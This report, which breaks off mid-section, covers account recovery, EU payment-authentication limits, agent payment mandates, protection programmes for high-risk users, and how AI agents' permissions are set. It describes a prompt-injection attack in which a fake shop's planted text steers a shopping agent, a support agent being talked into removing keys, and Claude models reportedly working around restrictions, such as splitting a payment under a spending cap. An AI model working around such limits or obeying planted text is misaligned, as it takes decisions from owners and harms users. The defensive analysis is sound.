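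Replacing a forgotten password counts as adding a credential if the owner can still log in another way, and as recovery only if they cannot. An operator could use the same distinction to let a support agent handle requests from people who have authenticated another way and escalate requests from those who can't.

### Telling the owner

The service must notify the owner when an account is recovered or a credential is added. It must support at least two contact addresses per account and send the notice to every non-postal address, so that it can still reach the owner if an intruder controls one mailbox and deletes the notice there. A letter is required only if the account was recovered at level 3 or if the only other address on file received the recovery code. Each notice must explain what to do if the owner did not make the request.

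The contact addresses therefore need protection too. NIST recommends letting users change them after authenticating at level 2, or at level 1 if the account supports nothing higher. It makes no similar recommendation for a locked-out user who asks support to change the address, which is the request a recovery agent receives.

Owners also have to understand the notice and act on it. *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications* (2022) collected 72 real notices about new logins and tested a typical one on 229 people. It warns that such messages can overwhelm readers with technical jargon and talk of bad consequences. A notice also does not stop an intruder by itself. The guidelines mention that recovery may involve a long wait but do not require one, so a letter about a level 3 account could arrive days after the intruder has taken it over.

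## Payment limits, delays and second approvals

An operator has to estimate the stakes of most accounts, but every payment order states an amount. Payment providers, such as banks and card issuers, can therefore demand more proof as the amount rises, and European Union law specifies when they must. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) contains the detailed rules now in force. By default, a customer who pays electronically must pass strong customer authentication (SCA), a form of MFA that requires at least two of the following: something only the customer knows, something only the customer has, and a physical trait such as a fingerprint.

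For online payments, SCA also ties the customer's approval to the details of the payment, a requirement the regulation calls dynamic linking. The provider must show the customer the amount and the payee, and the resulting code works only for that combination. If malware replaces the payee's account number after the customer approves the payment, the code becomes invalid. For a batch payment, the customer approves the total and the list of payees. An ordinary login code isn't tied to a particular action, so an intruder who obtains one can do anything the account allows.

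### Small payments

The provider may skip SCA for an online payment of up to €30 if, since the customer last passed SCA, the earlier small payments either total no more than €100 or number no more than five. The condition on earlier payments is meant to stop a thief from making hundreds of small ones.

Both counts cover previous payments only, so a thief can spend slightly more than the limits suggest. If a thief makes one €30 payment after another, the €100 rule allows the fourth without SCA because the first three total €90, but requires SCA for the fifth because the first four total €120. The five-payment rule allows six payments, or €180. The loss is small either way, but the count restarts whenever the real owner passes SCA for a purchase of their own, so a thief who waits could begin again.

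Contactless payments in shops have higher limits than online payments: €50 per payment, and either €150 in total or five payments in a row. The European Commission says it was more cautious with the online limits because the buyer is not physically present.

### Ceilings that depend on the provider's fraud rate

A second exemption allows much larger payments, but only for providers with little fraud. The provider divides the value of its fraudulent online payments over 90 days by the value of all its online payments of that type. The result must not exceed the reference rate for the payment's size:

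| Largest payment without SCA | Highest fraud rate, cards | Highest fraud rate, credit transfers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

Suppose a customer buys a €180 pair of headphones online by card. The price is too high for the small-payment exemption. Over the past 90 days, the provider has handled €1 billion of online card payments, of which €500,000 were fraudulent, so its fraud rate is 0.05%. Because that rate is below 0.06%, the provider's ceiling is €250.

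The provider must still check the payment in real time for unusual spending, unusual information about the device, malware, a known fraud pattern, an abnormal location for the customer and a high-risk location for the payee. If it finds any of these, the customer must pass SCA even though the amount is under the ceiling. Otherwise, the customer can buy the headphones without SCA.

A provider whose fraud rate rises to 0.07% must report this to its regulator immediately. After two consecutive quarters above the 0.06% reference rate, it loses the €250 ceiling, and buying the headphones requires SCA. It can use that ceiling again after one quarter at or below the reference rate, according to the European Commission.

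For cards, the ceiling rises fivefold from the first row to the last, while the permitted fraud rate falls to a thirteenth. The rate covers all of the provider's online payments of that type, including those that passed SCA, so a provider can't qualify for a high ceiling by keeping fraud low only on its exempted payments.

An operator could grant an AI agent autonomy in the same way. A support agent might approve larger refunds alone as long as its measured error rate stayed low. This improves on a fixed limit because the agent's permissions would depend on its record rather than the operator's optimism. But it needs a reliable count of errors, and it reacts slowly. The flaw in Meta's recovery tool lasted about six weeks, so a rule that waited for two bad quarters would not have switched the tool off. An average error rate is also a poor guide to the risk on the rare account where one error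 would be a disaster.

### Where the fraud went

The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, collects official figures for the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Fraud totalled €4.2 billion in 2024, up 17% from 2023, but this was about 0.002% of the value of all payments.

SCA seems to have made card fraud harder. In 2024, card payments within the EEA made without SCA had twice the fraud rate of those made with it. Card payments to recipients outside the EEA, where SCA may not be required, had a fraud rate about 17 times higher than domestic ones. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of SCA, since payments made without it differ in other ways. Among credit transfers, which send money directly from the payer's bank account, those with SCA had the higher fraud rate. The EBA and ECB attribute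 this to providers applying SCA to larger and riskier transfers while exempting safer ones, such as transfers between a customer's own accounts.

The exemption based on fraud rates covers payments that a provider has examined and judged low-risk, yet online card payments that used it had a fraud rate of 0.08% to 0.09% in 2024, roughly the same as the 0.091% for all online card payments. The EBA and ECB suggest that fraudsters may be targeting transactions that fall under commonly used exemptions, and that some keep card payments small to avoid detection or SCA.

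The larger change was in credit transfers, where fraud rose 24% to €2.5 billion. Cases in which a fraudster manipulated the payer into sending the money accounted for the entire increase. They grew from about €1.3 billion to €1.85 billion, or from 65% to 74% of the total, while all other credit-transfer fraud fell slightly.

A stricter identity check doesn't help here, because the person passing it is the real owner. Dynamic linking doesn't help either, because the customer sees the correct amount and payee and wants to pay. The figures begin in 2022, after SCA was in use, so they can't show that SCA drove criminals towards persuasion, but they are consistent with that explanation. The EBA and ECB observe that with fewer payments made without SCA, criminals have less room for indiscriminate attacks and have to tailor their approach to individual victims.

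A rule that reserved strict checks for unusually large transfers would also miss much of this fraud. The average fraudulent transfer was €2,155, compared with €5,370 for all transfers. Large business payments probably raise the overall average, but a sum that is routine for a company can be a pensioner's savings. Customers bore about 85% of the losses from credit-transfer fraud, compared with 38% for card fraud.

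### What the new EU rules change

The EU is adopting a new Payment Services Regulation in response to this shift. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a provisional agreement on 27 November 2025, according to the law firm DLA Piper's briefing *PSD3 and PSR* (2026). The Council adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026, according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). Parliament still had to vote, so the regulation was not yet law at the start of November 2026.

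The compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026) keeps SCA and dynamic linking but does not set the exemption amounts. The EBA must propose new ones within a year of the regulation taking effect, based on factors such as the level of fraud risk, the amount and whether the payer is a consumer. The €30 limit and the ceilings in the table may therefore change.

Customers would gain the right to set their own spending limits, either per payment or over a period, and the provider could not change these limits on its own initiative. If a customer raises a limit remotely, the increase takes effect only after four hours. The provider must notify the customer when the change is requested and again when the delay ends. Customers can shorten the delay or opt out of it, but that change also takes effect only after the existing delay. A thief who gets into the account therefore cannot remove the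 delay and immediately use a higher limit.

A four-hour delay is enough to interrupt a fraudster who keeps a victim on the phone and insists that the money must move now. It helps much less against someone who has spent months winning the victim's trust, or when the owner is asleep and doesn't see the notice.

The text also requires SCA when a customer changes a password or contact information online for any payment account, whatever its balance. European lawmakers have put the change that Meta's agent reportedly made readily under the same kind of check as a payment.

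### Holding a payment

A bank can sometimes see that a payment is suspicious when the customer cannot. Since October 2024, British law has let a payment provider hold an outgoing payment if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer and needs time to contact the customer or a third party, such as the police. The hold can last until the end of the fourth business day after the provider receives the order.

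The new EU regulation would go further by requiring a provider to suspend a payment when it has objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud. If the provider failed to do so, the customer would not bear the loss unless they were part of the fraud. The provider would also have to tell the customer enough to understand the risk, except for instant transfers. A mismatch between the payee's name and account number would not be sufficient grounds for suspension by itself.

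The Council of the EU also bars providers from refusing a payment that meets the terms of the customer's contract and raises no suspicion of fraud. Otherwise, a bank that pays for missed fraud but not for needless delays would have reason to hold almost every payment.

Consumers who pay a fraudster posing as their bank would get a full refund if they promptly notify the bank and report the fraud to the police. The bank could refuse if it proves that the customer committed fraud or was grossly negligent. The refunds would give banks a financial reason to improve the checks that stop fraudulent payments.

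Some delays apply to a recipient instead of to one suspicious payment. A bank can impose a cooling-off period on a newly added payee, during which the customer can send them little or nothing. This addresses a risk that a limit on amounts does not, since most frauds require sending money to an account the customer has not paid before. However, a customer who has to pay a new landlord or plumber today must also wait.

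Delays matter more for crypto assets, because usually no bank can reverse a completed transfer. Some exchanges let customers restrict withdrawals to a list of approved addresses, with a waiting period before a new address can receive anything. A wallet can also hold every withdrawal for a set time, during which the owner can cancel it. The owner must be able to cancel with a key or through a channel that a thief doesn't control, because otherwise the thief can block the cancellation and wait for the transfer to go through.

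### A second person

Companies often require one employee to enter a large payment and another to approve it. This stops a criminal who has stolen one employee's password, or a dishonest employee acting alone, from moving the money. The rule also offers some protection against persuasion, because the second employee hasn't been on the phone with the fraudster.

The protection a second approval offers depends on what the second person can check independently. Two employees who see only the same false invoice may both be fooled. Calling the supplier on a number the company already had adds more protection than another signature. How carefully people read what they approve is also an open question.

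Current EU law lets companies skip strong customer authentication if they use dedicated payment processes that regulators consider at least as secure. Credit transfers made this way had a fraud rate of about 0.0001%, a tenth of the rate for all credit transfers. The figures don't show how many of these processes use two approvers, and fraudsters may avoid such payments for other reasons. Still, business payments can be very large, so this is good evidence that losses on high-stakes payments need not be high when the controls suit the payment.

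### When an agent pays

SCA is designed for a customer who is present to see the amount and the payee. An owner who asks an agent to buy running shoes when the price drops may be asleep when it does, and can't approve the shop or the price in advance because neither is known yet.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, records what the owner has authorised in cryptographically signed mandates. In the version Google published then, an owner who is present signs a cart mandate that fixes the items, the merchant and the price. An owner who will be absent signs an intent mandate beforehand, which describes the purchase and sets conditions such as a maximum price and an expiry date. Anyone who handles the payment can check the signature, and the agent cannot change the terms without invalidating it.

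In April 2025, Visa and Mastercard announced schemes that give an agent a token to use in place of the card number. The card network can then recognise that agent's payments and apply the owner's limits to them, so a thief can do less with a stolen token than with a stolen card number.

A cart mandate gives much the same protection as dynamic linking. An intent mandate is weaker because it authorises a range of purchases, and its strength depends on how narrow a range the owner set. European law already allows some flexibility of this kind. A customer can approve a maximum amount when the final price is unknown, and the new regulation would let customers set up certain recurring transfers with a single SCA, provided that the underlying agreement specifies how often and how much they will pay.

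A signed mandate also leaves open who pays when the agent is deceived. Under the new EU text, a payment that a third party initiates or alters without the customer's consent is unauthorised, even if that party used the customer's real credentials. This seems to cover a thief who takes control of the agent. It fits less well when the agent is misled by a dishonest web page into a bad purchase that the mandate allows, because the owner did consent to a purchase of that description, much as a manipulated customer consents to a transfer.

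### Splitting a sum

A limit on each payment is easy to avoid. If an agent may spend up to €500 at a time, an attacker who controls it can take €3,000 in six payments. The EU exemption based on fraud rates has the same gap, because it caps each payment but not the total. The provider's check for unusual spending is the only safeguard against several payments just under the cap.

An agent might also split a payment without an attacker prompting it. Anthropic found Claude models working around restrictions to complete a task, and an agent with a €500 limit could similarly split an €800 order into two of €400. The owner would lose the chance to decide whether to spend €800, even though nothing was stolen.

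The remedy is a running total, as it is for an agent that copies a customer list one record at a time. If the agent has spent A in the current period and wants to spend x more, the gate permits the payment only if

A + x ≤ L

where L is the limit for the period. With a limit of €500 a day, stealing €3,000 takes six days instead of a few seconds, and the owner has that long to notice. The details matter, though. If the period is a calendar day, the agent can spend €500 just before midnight and another €500 just after, so the total should cover the previous 24 hours. If two copies of the agent each request €300 at the same moment, both may see a total of zero and both may pass. The gate has to reserve the first sum before it considers the second. The total must also cover all of the owner's agents and cards.

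The new EU rules would let customers choose a limit per payment or over a period. With only a per-payment limit, a large sum can still leave the account as several smaller payments, so the period limit is more important for an agent.

### The right amount to the wrong payee

A spending cap does not control who gets the money. Suppose the owner of the shopping agent signs an intent mandate for running shoes at up to €150 from any shop. An attacker sets up a fake shop, offers the shoes for €149, and plants text on the page that persuades the agent to buy there. The signature is valid, the purpose matches and the price is under the cap. The cap limits the loss to €149 but does not prevent the theft, and the attacker can repeat it against every agent that visits the page.

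Limiting the agent to named merchants would stop this particular attack. EU law takes a similar approach in its exemption for trusted payees. The customer must pass SCA to add a payee to the list, and the provider may then skip it for later payments to that payee. But the exemption has no limit on the amount, and credit transfers to trusted payees had a higher fraud rate than credit transfers overall. A list can include a payee whom a fraudster persuaded the customer to add. It can also include a marketplace where anyone can open a shop, and that entry gives little information about the seller who receives the money.

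An agent's mandate therefore needs to restrict both the amount and the payee. The agent could pay a familiar shop up to the running limit without asking, while a first payment to an unknown shop would need the owner's confirmation even at €20. A change to a known supplier's bank details should count as a new payee, since criminals who send false invoices often rely on that change. The owner's confirmation helps only if the gate takes the payee's identity from the payment order itself, because a description written by the agent could repeat whatever a fake shop told it.

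## Protection programmes for people at high risk

An operator often cannot tell from an account that its owner is a dissident or a journalist with confidential sources. Several companies therefore offer a protection programme, a set of stricter account settings for people at high risk. Owners who join one tell the company that the stakes are high, so it doesn't have to guess from follower counts or read their messages.

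The programmes protect different things. Google, OpenAI and Meta make it harder for anyone else to log in as the owner. Google and OpenAI also restrict account recovery, where a support agent could do the most harm. Apple and WhatsApp mainly limit what strangers can send to a person's phone, and Microsoft warns people about attacks. OpenAI has a second setting that restricts what ChatGPT may do.

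### Stricter login and recovery

Google's *Common questions with Advanced Protection Program* sets out the main rules of a programme that covers the whole account. Members must sign in with a passkey or a security key. Only verified third-party apps can access sensitive data such as Gmail messages and Drive files, so a member may have to stop using an email program or a script. Google also revokes app passwords, which let some programs log in without a second proof of identity, and checks suspicious downloads more strictly. Membership is free, but anyone who prefers security keys to passkeys may have to buy them.

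A member who is locked out must ask Google to recover the account and wait a few days while it verifies their identity. Google emails the recovery address when the member can sign in again and advises them to turn Advanced Protection back on. The account apparently comes out of recovery under the ordinary rules, so an impostor who passed the identity check would not face the stricter ones. To make lockouts rarer, Google requires people to add recovery options when they enrol, such as a phone number and an email address or a second key, according to Google's *Passkeys are now available for high risk users*.

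Google also warns that an attacker who breaks into a member's Apple iCloud account may get into Gmail without a security key, because a new device restored from an iPhone's iCloud backup is already signed in to the Google account. Google advises members to put security keys on their iCloud accounts too.

OpenAI launched a stricter security programme for ChatGPT accounts on 30 April 2026. *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (OpenAI, 2026) lists journalists, elected officials, political dissidents and researchers among the people the programme is meant for, though any eligible user can opt in. Members need at least two passkeys or security keys, one of which must work across devices. OpenAI then disables passwords, login codes and recovery by email or text message. It also shortens login sessions, sends an alert at each login and stops using the member's conversations to train its models.

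A member who loses both keys can use a recovery key saved during enrolment. OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*, the help article for the programme, says that the account unlocks 48 hours after someone enters a valid recovery key. A member who suspects theft can replace the recovery keys, which invalidates the old ones, but OpenAI does not say whether this stops a recovery already under way. A member who loses both keys and all the recovery keys may lose the account permanently.

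If the owner of an ordinary ChatGPT account with MFA is locked out, OpenAI says its support team can verify them over a few days and then provide a one-time login by email. For members of Advanced Account Security, the support team cannot reset a password, add or remove a sign-in method, or remove the account from the programme to restore access.

Meta chooses who joins Facebook Protect. It first tested the programme in 2018, expanded it before the 2020 US election and began introducing it worldwide in September 2021, according to Meta's *Expanding Facebook Protect To More Countries* (2021). Selected users had to turn on MFA, and Meta monitored their accounts for hacking threats. Stuff's *Facebook Protect is forcing 2FA on users for their own good* (2022), written by journalists whom Meta had selected, called the programme "not really optional unless you plan to stop using the service".

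The programme is now called Advanced Protection, and Meta describes it in almost the same words as before. It remains compulsory for "certain accounts" and does not cover WhatsApp. Members can keep their passwords and apps, so they give up less than members of Google's or OpenAI's programmes, but Meta's description includes no promise of stricter account recovery.

### Protecting phones, messages and the assistant itself

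Microsoft AccountGuard is mainly a warning service. According to Microsoft's *Expanding AccountGuard to counter growing cyber threats in Africa* (2024), it alerts organisations when known state hackers attack their official accounts or the personal accounts of people such as campaign staff and board members. Covering personal accounts is useful because a hacker who cannot get into a candidate's campaign mailbox may try the private one. In 2021 Microsoft gave members in 31 democracies additional tools for controlling who can log in, at no extra cost.

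AccountGuard has the narrowest eligibility rules of any programme here. Microsoft offers it only to existing Microsoft 365 customers in certain countries and fields of work, according to *What is AccountGuard?*. Local regulations also keep Microsoft from offering it to state political campaigns in six US states, including Colorado and Wisconsin. An activist who works alone would probably not qualify.

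Apple's Lockdown Mode, released in 2022, makes a device harder to infect with spyware. Apple's *Harden your devices against mercenary spyware with Lockdown Mode* explains that it blocks most message attachments other than images, turns off some web features and rejects invitations from strangers. It also disconnects the phone from insecure Wi-Fi networks and turns off 2G. Anyone can use it, but they must turn it on separately for each device.

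WhatsApp followed in January 2026, announcing Strict Account Settings for people such as journalists and public figures (Meta, *WhatsApp Strict Account Settings*, 2026). The setting blocks attachments and media from unknown senders and silences calls from strangers. Users can turn it off at any time (Gulf News, *WhatsApp launches strict account settings to block cyberattacks*).

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode is the only one of these settings that reduces an agent's permitted autonomy. It is designed to counter prompt injection that tries to send a user's private data to an attacker. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* explains that the setting blocks the routes by which data could leave but does not remove the injected text. With the setting on, ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages and cannot use agent mode or deep research, or download files. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Account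 Security Controls* reports that enterprise customers got the setting in February 2026 and that it began reaching personal accounts in early June.

The setting has two large gaps. It does not limit network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which may have access to a user's most valuable files. Users of personal accounts can also turn the setting off for a single chat, which helps when they need live search results but leaves them more exposed if that chat contains an attack.

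The table compares the programmes' terms.

| Programme | Who can use it | Voluntary? | What members give up | Way back in after a lockout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google Advanced Protection | Google account holders; work accounts need the administrator's permission | Yes | Unverified apps that need email or files | Recovery request, then a wait of a few days |
| OpenAI Advanced Account Security | Eligible personal ChatGPT accounts | Yes, except for some cyber security users | Passwords, login codes, recovery through support | Spare key, or recovery key and a 48-hour wait |
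| Meta Advanced Protection | Accounts facing increased risk | Compulsory for certain accounts | Login without MFA | No separate route announced |
| Microsoft AccountGuard | Certain Microsoft 365 customers | Yes | Little, since it mainly adds alerts | No separate route announced |
| Apple Lockdown Mode | Owners of supported devices | Yes | Most attachments, some web features and calls | Doesn't govern account recovery |
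| WhatsApp Strict Account Settings | WhatsApp users | Yes | Media and calls from strangers | No separate route announced |
| ChatGPT Lockdown Mode | Eligible personal and business accounts | Yes, but workplace administrators can assign it | Live browsing, agent mode, deep research | Doesn't govern account recovery |

The exception covers cyber security users to whom OpenAI gives its most capable and permissive models for defending computer systems. Since 1 June 2026, individual members of that scheme have had to enrol in the protection programme. OpenAI has made strict login a condition of access to a dangerous tool, so it does not have to judge how famous or vulnerable each person is.

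### Why people at risk do not enrol

Meta has published the clearest figures on uptake. Between the start of Facebook Protect's worldwide expansion and December 2021, more than 1.5 million accounts turned it on, and nearly 950,000 of them (about 63%) were new to multi-factor authentication. Meta considered these accounts likely targets, yet most had lacked this basic protection until Meta pressed them to adopt it. The figures are self-reported and do not measure how many takeovers the programme prevented.

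*A Framework for Unifying At-Risk User Research* (Warford et al., 2021) reviewed 95 papers on 31 at-risk groups, from activists and refugees to children. It found that people may be at risk because of what they do, who they are, where they are or whom they are with. The obstacles to protecting themselves included competing priorities, a lack of awareness and technology built on assumptions that did not fit their lives.

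Many people at risk worry less about hacking than about other things. In *Experiencing Apple's Lockdown Mode*, Mader, Eichenmüller and colleagues (2024) cite a 2020 study in which only 5 of 50 Black Lives Matter activists expressed concern about hacking or weaknesses in their devices. Their own interviews with democracy activists in several countries suggested that people at risk may never have heard of Lockdown Mode. Those who have must find it at the bottom of a settings menu, where Apple warns that most people never face the attacks it guards against. Apple publishes little about who the likely attackers are, so users have few facts for judging whether they are an exception.

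Mader also used an iPhone in Lockdown Mode for three months in 2023 and kept a daily journal. On most days the phone worked much as usual. But a route map disappeared from a website during a hike, and Messages would not open PDF or Word files. Opening one there required turning off Lockdown Mode for the whole phone, and Mader doubted that people who had to do this regularly would keep turning it back on. The mode also blocked FaceTime calls from people Mader had not called before, which would be a serious problem for a reporter waiting to hear from a new source.

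This is one computer scientist's experience, and Mader was not at high risk. It shows what living with the restrictions is like, but not how many journalists or activists try the mode and then stop using it. Access Now, which runs a digital security helpline for activists and journalists, welcomes the mode but notes in *Information about Apple Lockdown Mode* that many of the people it helps cannot afford Apple devices.

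Organisations could solve part of the problem by enrolling everyone. Google recommends its programme to political campaign teams and has arranged free security keys for eligible teams, but its published answers conflict on whether an administrator can enrol all accounts or must leave the choice to each user. Mader and colleagues describe a more successful approach by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, which made encryption the default and had people on hand to help. The consortium kept its Panama Papers investigation secret among nearly 400 journalists, many with little experience of secure software.

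Survivors of domestic abuse face a different difficulty, because these programmes are mostly designed for attackers who are far away. A passkey can rely on the phone's unlock PIN, which an abusive partner may know. Google's programme also leaves shared smart-home systems exposed, because any member of a Google Home household can see activity in the home and remove other members. Google advises adding only people you trust and having all of them join Advanced Protection, which does not help someone whose partner is the threat. Mader and colleagues note that Lockdown Mode offers no private space on a shared device.

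A person's risk can also change quickly, for example when a reporter publishes a story that angers a government. In *Supporting the Digital Safety of At-Risk Users*, Matthews, Kissner and colleagues (2025) draw on more than nine years of work at Google. Their framework distinguishes between preventing, watching for, responding to and recovering from an attack. Strict login rules mainly help with prevention, and require the owner to obtain keys and save recovery codes in advance. Someone who first hears of the programme during an attack may not have time to do either.

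### Company statements and outside evidence

Apple stated in March 2026 that it was not aware of any successful mercenary spyware attack on a device in Lockdown Mode. This is encouraging after more than three years, but Apple can know only about attacks that have been discovered. It is also unclear how many likely targets use the mode, so the absence of known victims is hard to interpret.

Some outside evidence suggests that Lockdown Mode works. Mader and colleagues cite an analysis indicating that it can block and reveal one method of installing Pegasus, spyware sold to governments. They also cite reports that the FBI could not get into the seized iPhone of the American reporter Hannah Natanson, which was in Lockdown Mode, though nobody has established that the mode was the reason. However, another project showed that a website can detect when a visitor is using the mode, so a hostile site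 could pick out people who believe they are targets.

Microsoft's evidence is weaker. The company reported that customers who used AccountGuard's added login tools improved their identity security score by 18%, according to Neowin's *Microsoft expands AccountGuard features to high-risk entities in 31 countries*. Scores of this kind generally reward customers for adopting recommended settings, so an increase doesn't measure how many break-ins the tools stopped.

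The best evidence for login rules like Google's and OpenAI's comes from research on security keys rather than on the programmes themselves. None of these sources compares members' takeover rates with those of similar people who did not join. That comparison would be difficult, since people often enrol because they expect an attack. A programme could therefore work well, and its members could still be attacked more often than the general public.

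### What happened when Meta kept a list

Voluntary programmes miss people who never enrol, so an operator might prefer to make its own list of important accounts. Meta has long kept such lists for cross-check, a system it used for content moderation rather than login or account recovery. When Meta judged that a post from a listed account broke its rules, it left the post up while more staff reviewed it. For most other users, it removed such posts immediately.

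The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, examined the company's cross-check system after a former employee, Frances Haugen, disclosed documents about it. In its 2022 *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*, the Board found that the system's lists served Meta's business interests more than the human rights aims the company had described.

Until September 2020, most Meta employees could add an account to the list, according to the Oversight Board. Meta later limited this to a designated group and set general criteria for inclusion. One team made sure that all eligible government officials were on the list, and businesses could qualify through their spending or the revenue they generated. For journalists and human rights defenders, Meta had no comprehensive system and relied on staff who knew the local market. Meta also considered how senior an executive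 would have to deal with a mistake, which favoured people who could complain to top executives.

The United States and Canada had 9% of Facebook's monthly users but 20% of listed accounts and 42% of the posts that went through this review.

A list for stricter account recovery could acquire the same bias, because staff are more likely to know about an advertiser than a dissident in a country where the company has no office. But influential people might ask for exemptions from strict recovery, because it is often a nuisance, whereas cross-check was a privilege. Meta had trouble with exemptions too. Under a separate system, different teams exempted certain accounts from particular rules, and these exemptions added up until some accounts escaped many kinds of enforcement. Meta told the Board that this was inadvertent.

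Reviews were also slow. Meta aimed to complete the first stage within 12 to 120 hours, but a final decision took more than five days on average. The average was about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for posts from Afghanistan and Syria. One post waited 222 days. Meta had put more accounts on the list than its reviewers could handle.

These delays mostly hurt people other than the account owner, because harmful posts stayed visible. For example, the footballer Neymar posted intimate images of someone without that person's consent, and they drew 56 million views before Meta removed them, according to an internal review reported by The Guardian. In account recovery, the same staff shortage would hurt the owner. A candidate who waited 12 days to regain an account could miss the end of an election campaign.

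The Board also criticised Meta for failing to show that it measured whether the extra review produced more accurate decisions. Meta recorded how often reviewers cleared a post that it had first judged to be a violation, and for listed accounts this share ranged from 30% to 90% over the year. This share doesn't measure accuracy, because a reviewer who clears a post can be wrong. An operator with stricter recovery rules would likewise need to know how many of the people it turned away were owners rather than impostors.

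The Board wanted Meta to mark some listed accounts publicly and to let people apply for the list. Meta refused to mark the accounts because this could make them targets, and it decided not to notify their owners directly for similar reasons. It also rejected public applications, arguing that people would try to abuse the system. The risk of making members targets applies to any protection programme whose members outsiders can identify. The objection to applications is weaker for a strict login programme, since joining one gives no freedom to break rules. Keeping owners uninformed is also less practical, because they cannot prepare keys for rules they do not know about.

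### Whether support agents must follow the stricter rules

A protection programme is no more secure than the people and software that can override it. An attacker who can persuade a support agent to remove a member's security keys does not need to get past the keys.

OpenAI has the clearest public policy, which is that it does not let its support team restore access to members' accounts. An impostor therefore gains nothing by persuading the team, whether a person or an AI agent answers. OpenAI does not disclose whether software enforces this rule or staff are only told to refuse, and the difference would matter if an AI agent had the tools to restore access.

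Google promises individual members a slower identity check but does not explain what its support agents can see or do. Members at an organisation can recover their accounts through the administrator, according to Google's *Protect users with the Advanced Protection Program*. An attacker may then target the organisation's help desk, whose staff may know the member's voice but may not be trained to spot impostors.

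Meta has not said publicly whether its AI support assistant can detect that an account is in Advanced Protection. The Instagram takeovers suggest that the programme had gaps regardless. Meta said that attackers could log in only to accounts without MFA. If they used the recovery tool to take over the accounts of Sephora and the Space Force's John Bentivegna, then neither account had MFA on, although both were obvious candidates for a programme that requires it. In that case, Meta either had not selected them or had not enforced the requirement on Instagram.

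MFA worked for most owners who had it because the login page enforced it, whether or not the recovery tool had information about it. Telling an agent that an account is enrolled is a weaker safeguard, because the agent may ignore this or reveal it to an attacker who asks. But without that information, the agent may tell a locked-out member to wait for a reset email that will never arrive. Giving everyone the same reply, which can hide an account's tier, would also help with this if the reply covered the recovery routes for both members and non-members.

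Removing support's power to intervene could also help an intruder lock out an account's real owner. After getting into an ordinary ChatGPT account, the intruder could try to enrol it in Advanced Account Security with their own keys. Enrolment signs out every device, and under the published rules support could not remove the new keys to let the owner back in. OpenAI mentions no waiting period in its instructions. A delay before enrolment takes effect, with a notice to the existing contact addresses, would give the owner a chance to object, but it would also leave genuine members under the weaker rules for a little longer.

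## How agents' permissions are made to depend on what they touch

A protection programme restrains a support agent only if the agent's software takes account of it. Agents that browse websites and use apps for people already have rules about what they may touch, but most depend on the type of action or website, and hardly any on the value of the particular account.

### Rules in current products

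OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers whose agents operate websites and apps through the screen, sets three levels of control:

- The user must take over for the final step of changing a password, and for getting past a browser's security warning or a paywall.
- The agent must ask right before certain actions, such as deleting data, changing account permissions, installing software, sending a message or completing a financial transaction.
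- The agent can log in to a site, upload files or rename them without asking again if the user's original request explicitly allowed it.

These levels depend on the action, so deleting a scratch file needs the same confirmation as deleting the only copy of a company's records. A separate rule depends on the type of data. The agent must confirm before typing sensitive information, such as medical details or a one-time code, into a form. OpenAI also advises developers to decide in advance which sites and accounts an agent may reach and which actions it may take, so a developer could put a particular account off limits.

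The guide does not list changing an account's email address. The nearest entry, changes to account permissions and persistent access, requires confirmation, while a password change requires the user to take over from the agent. The Instagram takeovers show why this difference matters, since whoever controls the email address can usually reset the password.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the rules for the company's browsing agent at its launch in July 2025. OpenAI trained the agent to refuse bank transfers and gambling, and to ask before completing a purchase or sending an email. When the agent was logged in to an email or banking account, a setting called Watch Mode paused it if the user became inactive or left the conversation. Watch Mode depended on the kind of site, so a bank account holding $50 and one holding $5 million got the same supervision.

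In OpenAI's tests, the agent refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks such as transfers, compared with 98% for an earlier OpenAI agent. It asked for confirmation before 91% of the actions that called for it, a figure OpenAI considers an underestimate. It also asked before nearly all financial transactions and permission changes, so if it wrongly accepted a transfer, it would probably still have asked before sending the money. However, the AI Agent Index's entry *ChatGPT Agent* notes that the agent can sometimes carry on when the user does not answer a request for feedback.

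Anthropic and Google have both restricted their browser agents based on the type of site. When Anthropic began piloting Claude in the Chrome browser in August 2025, it blocked whole categories of sites, including financial services. Google announced in December 2025 that its agent in Chrome would ask the user before opening banking or medical sites. Google uses a fixed list to identify those sites, so the model does not decide which ones are sensitive.

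| Company | Site or action | Response | What the rule depends on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI (developer guide) | Final step of a password change | User takes over | Action |
| OpenAI (developer guide) | Deletions, permission changes, financial transactions | Confirmation | Action |
| OpenAI (developer guide) | Typing sensitive details into a form | Confirmation | Type of data |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT agent, 2025) | Bank transfers, gambling | Refusal | Action |
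| OpenAI (ChatGPT agent, 2025) | Logged-in email and bank accounts | User must watch | Kind of site |
| Anthropic (Chrome pilot, 2025) | Financial services sites | Blocked | Kind of site |
| Anthropic (Chrome pilot, 2025) | Purchases, publishing, sharing personal data | Confirmation | Action |
| Google (Chrome, 2025) | Banking and medical sites | Confirmation | Kind of site |
| Google (Chrome, 2025) | Purchases, messages, signing in with a saved password | Confirmation | Action |

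None of these rules depends on the value of the particular object. One reason is that a browsing agent works on other companies' websites, where it cannot look up what an account is worth before opening it. It also usually acts for the account's owner, who knows the value and can be asked. A support agent's operator, by contrast, holds the account records and could look up a tier, but the person in the chat may be an attacker, so the agent cannot rely on their confirmation.

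### Asking the model to follow a rule

An operator can write a rule into the agent's instructions and rely on the model to follow it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how much this helps. OpenAI tested models in simulated offices with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely. The models worked with and without a confirmation policy, which is instructions on when to stop and get the user's approval.

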